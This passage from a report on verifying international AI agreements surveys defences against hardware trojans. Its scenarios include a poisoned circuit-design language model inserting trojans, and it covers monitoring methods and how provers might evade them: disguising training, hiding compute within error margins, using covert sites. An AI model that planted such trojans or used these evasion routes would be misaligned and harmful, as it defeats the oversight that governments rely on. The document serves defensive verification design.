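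A verifier may also want to know whether the model really made those choices, because a dishonest designer could add a trojan by hand and blame the model. It would then have to repeat the model's work exactly. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what a prover would have to record for someone else to repeat an AI computation:

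- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format that the chip used
- how the prover divided the work between chips
- the versions of all the software
- how many requests the chip processed together at each step

These details matter because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, −1,000 and 0.4. In that order, it gets 0.4. If it adds −1,000 and 0.4 first, it rounds −999.6 to −1,000, and the total is 0. A tiny difference like this can change which word a language model picks next, and everything it writes afterwards.

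The record for an agent that designs circuits would have to be longer, and include the random seed (the number that determines its random choices), its instructions, every file it read and the output of every tool it ran. Intermediate files would help the most. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 steps and the verifier can reproduce each one with 99.9% probability. The chance of reproducing the whole run is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. With the intermediate files, the verifier can check each step from its recorded starting point, and will have to investigate one mismatch on average.

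The verifier can't save much work by checking only a sample of the steps. Sampling works well for finding cheating spread over many steps, but one altered step is enough to add a trojan. Checking 100 of the 1,000 steps would give only a 10% chance of catching it.

A dishonest designer could also manipulate the record by trying many seeds until the model happened to write a circuit with a useful flaw, then presenting that run as the only one. For a similar problem in AI training, Baker and colleagues mention requiring verifiably random starting values. A verifier could likewise supply part of the seed for each design run. The designer could also send the verifier a hash of each file as soon as the file exists. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so the designer could keep its files secret but could not rewrite them later without detection.

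Good records would make it much easier to repeat a design run and to trace a trojan to its source. If someone discovered two years later that a model had been poisoned, the records would show which chips contain its circuits. But they would not expose the poisoning, because repeating the run would reproduce the trojan.

Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews as a separate check. An expert with manufacturing experience told them that many people in a factory would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, so this check could work well against a factory trojan. It may not expose a trojan that came from a poisoned model, because perhaps nobody at the design company would know about it.

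### A separate security processor

The verifier's task is easier if only a small part of the hardware has to be trustworthy. One option is a hardware security module, a part that does only security work, such as storing keys and signing messages. Baker and colleagues report that leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, lack one and instead use a processor that also has other functions.

A small module is easier to check at every step. Its designer has less to disclose, and the laboratory can scan the module alone. The designer also doesn't need machine-learning tools, because a slightly larger or slower layout would hardly matter in such a small circuit. Researchers have broken such modules, though. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one from Intel that had a high security certification.

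The verifier also has to check how the module connects to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that the module could be a decoy, a genuine and flawless security processor that the rest of the chip does not use.

In *Part II* of a three-part report, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The main parts of the system are a "guarantee processor", which monitors an AI chip and checks that the chip's work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure around the processor and chip, which reveals tampering or disables the chip in response. The processor's design would be open so outsiders could look for backdoors.

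In the strongest version, called an interlock, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data moving in and out of the AI chip, so it can check the work without trusting what happens inside the chip. One way to build an interlock is to modify the network card through which the chip exchanges data with others. A third party might be able to do this without the chip manufacturer's help.

The location of the guarantee processor affects what the verifier still has to trust. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

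| Where the checks run | Advantage | Drawback | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the AI chip | Hard to disconnect or tamper with | Needs the manufacturer's help and can't be added to existing chips | The processor and its connections to the rest of the chip |
| On an added part | Works with existing chips | Easier to separate from the chip | The added part and its enclosure |
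| In the chip's existing firmware | Quicker than new hardware | Auditors would find it hard to check on a closed design | The chip itself |

An added part is the most attractive option for a verifier who distrusts the AI chip's designer, because an independent team can design it. Firmware checks are the least attractive, because the firmware runs on the distrusted chip.

Open designs help because each government can convert the same public RTL into a netlist with its own tools and check the result with its own software. An expert told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does 90% of its attack testing on open systems because they are much easier to study. But publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it, so the verifier would still have to take apart a sample of the finished processors. Petrie and Aarne list freedom from backdoors and third-party checks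 among their design goals, but have not yet shown that a working system meets them.

### Proof of a narrow block

A verifier can also ask for mathematical proof that a small block obeys a stated rule. For a licence checker, the rule might be that no input can unlock the chip without a valid signature. Equivalence checking needs a trusted description of the whole circuit, but here the verifier needs only the rule. The verifier can write that rule itself, so the method still works when a language model wrote the RTL.

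The proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down. A licence checker could obey this rule and still leak its key through its power consumption. Baker and colleagues describe such proofs as laborious and hard to apply to complex hardware, though they expect AI could reduce the work.

A proven block can also check the work of a much larger one. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research design that puts a small "sentry" between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The processor sends the sentry each step of its calculation, the sentry repeats the arithmetic, and no output leaves until the results match. A trojan in the processor could therefore stop the work but would struggle to send out a wrong answer. The prototype sentry needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough to make formal proof realistic.

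### Chips from several suppliers

If the verifier runs the same calculation on chips from different suppliers, a trojan that changes the answer on one will cause a disagreement. Two chips are enough to show that something is wrong. With three, the verifier can also identify which chip is compromised, provided that only one contains an active trojan.

Cross-checking chips from different suppliers is much weaker if the suppliers share a design tool, a language model or a factory. Every chip receives the same inputs, so an input that triggered a shared trojan in one would trigger it in the rest at the same moment, and all would give the same wrong answer.

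Comparing answers doesn't expose a trojan that leaks secrets without changing the result. It also requires honest chips to give identical answers, so the verifier has to control the rounding differences described above.

### Measuring from outside

Sensors such as power meters, and taps on network cables, can monitor a chip without relying on its own circuits. For example, a trojan that made the chip's internal counter run slow would not affect a power meter on the supply cable.

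Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each use 700 watts, and its power meters read 7 megawatts, so all the chips are running. If the declared work accounts for only 5 megawatts, the other 2 megawatts are enough to run about 2,900 chips on undeclared work. But if the estimate could be wrong by 5% of the total, the prover could hide the work of 500 chips within the error. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurement suits agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

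It is harder to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, gives an example in which training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and running a finished model uses 20%. A government could disguise training by slowing it until it also used 20%. Training would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which the government might accept.

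Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit how much data the cables can carry. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside, with enough capacity for the text users send and receive but not for the data chips exchange during a large training run. This probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and a trojan inside the chips could not make the cable faster. The limit would become less effective if researchers found ways to train models with much less communication.

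Traffic to and from a server can reach about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a network tap that stored the traffic could keep only random samples. Taps on the links between individual chips would capture more, but Baker and colleagues say engineers would have to modify some of the most advanced and secret parts of the system.

The taps and sensors also contain chips, and the prover may suspect them of spying. Both sides would have to agree on a simple design and take apart a random sample of the devices. This is much easier for a power sensor than for an AI chip.

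A verifier may still want to run the prover's software on the prover's type of chip, for example to learn how fast the software should run. A trojan could distort that test. The verifier could have the prover convert the software to run on trusted hardware, or it could simulate the chip. One expert estimated the overhead of simulation at around 10,000 times, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

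### Lead times

Each of these approaches takes time to build, and some depend on chips that manufacturers have not yet designed.

| Measure | Estimated time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and their locations | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security, until they make up most of the stock | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
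| Guarantee processor inside new AI chips, until older ones no longer matter for the most advanced AI | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Elsewhere in the same report, they estimate that the full FlexHEG design would take 2–5 years, rather than 1–3.

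Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the chip designs would take 1–4 years, and that the new chips would then take 2.7–3.9 years to displace the old. If a manufacturer started at the beginning of 2027, it would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. They wanted FlexHEG in large-scale use by 2027, which only an added part or a firmware change could have achieved. Progress in computing could also slow, which would keep older chips useful for longer.

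Scher and Thiergart also consider a data centre that both sides trust, where a verifier could repeat some of the prover's work. They think establishing one might take years of collaboration, because somebody would have to rule out backdoors from every company in the supply chain.

### A system without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya proposes to avoid that problem, claiming in a draft that "there is no need for mutually trusted chips" if each side has some chips it trusts and the two sides check each other's results.

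1. Inspectors fit taps to the network links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The taps calculate hashes of the traffic and send the verifier only those.
2. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the taps send nothing else. It keeps the traffic or a way to reproduce it.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The prover has to produce the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation.
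4. Three small computer clusters inside the prover's building each repeat the computation and check it against the rules. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three are cut off from outside networks.
5. The verdict leaves the building only if the clusters agree. A disagreement starts an investigation.

The only parts both sides must inspect are simple ones, such as splitters that copy the light in an optical fibre. These contain no logic circuits where a trojan could hide.

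A trojan in the prover's AI chips matters much less under this system. Nobody relies on the chip's own counter, so a false count would not mislead anyone. If a trojan changed a model's answers, as in the attack split between a model and its chip, the clusters would get a different answer when they repeated a request that had triggered it. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the work broke the rules.

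Someone still has to be able to trust the chips in the clusters. Cankaya proposes that each side trust only chips it made and assembled at home. But a domestic factory may make chips from a design produced with foreign software, or written with help from a language model trained abroad. Untrusted design tools therefore remain a problem, though for a few small clusters instead of millions of AI chips. In those clusters, the verifier could use older, slower chips and check their designs thoroughly.

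Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a computation's result is correct without revealing the private data involved, could eventually replace the clusters. The verifier does not need to trust the chip that produces the proof, because a wrong result would fail the check. In one experiment, a graphics processor took 803 seconds to prove one request to a model with 13 billion parameters, a rate of about 108 requests a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 such processors, in a data centre with 200,000, could limit undetected violations to 0.028% of requests. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many processors for the same result.

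The proposal is an early draft, and Cankaya published it partly to invite corrections. It depends on guards and inspectors to stop the prover from bypassing the taps, and on shielding against hidden radio or power-line signals. Some parts do not exist yet, including a fixed-circuit filter to remove messages hidden in the form or timing of network traffic. The argument for cross-checking is strong in principle, but nobody has tested the whole system against a capable attacker.

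Even if the taps worked perfectly, they would cover only the data centres where inspectors had installed them. A government that controlled its own chip companies could make extra chips, put them in a building the verifier didn't know about, and break the agreement there. No tap would record the traffic, and the cross-checks at the declared sites would all pass.

Closing this gap requires tracking the chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because covert sites are hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run across many smaller sites. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips throughout their lives, using cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake.

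Physical marks or seals would be safer identifiers than a secret key inside the chip, because a trojan could leak the key. The verifier would still need access to the factories, because the sample would not include chips that were never registered.
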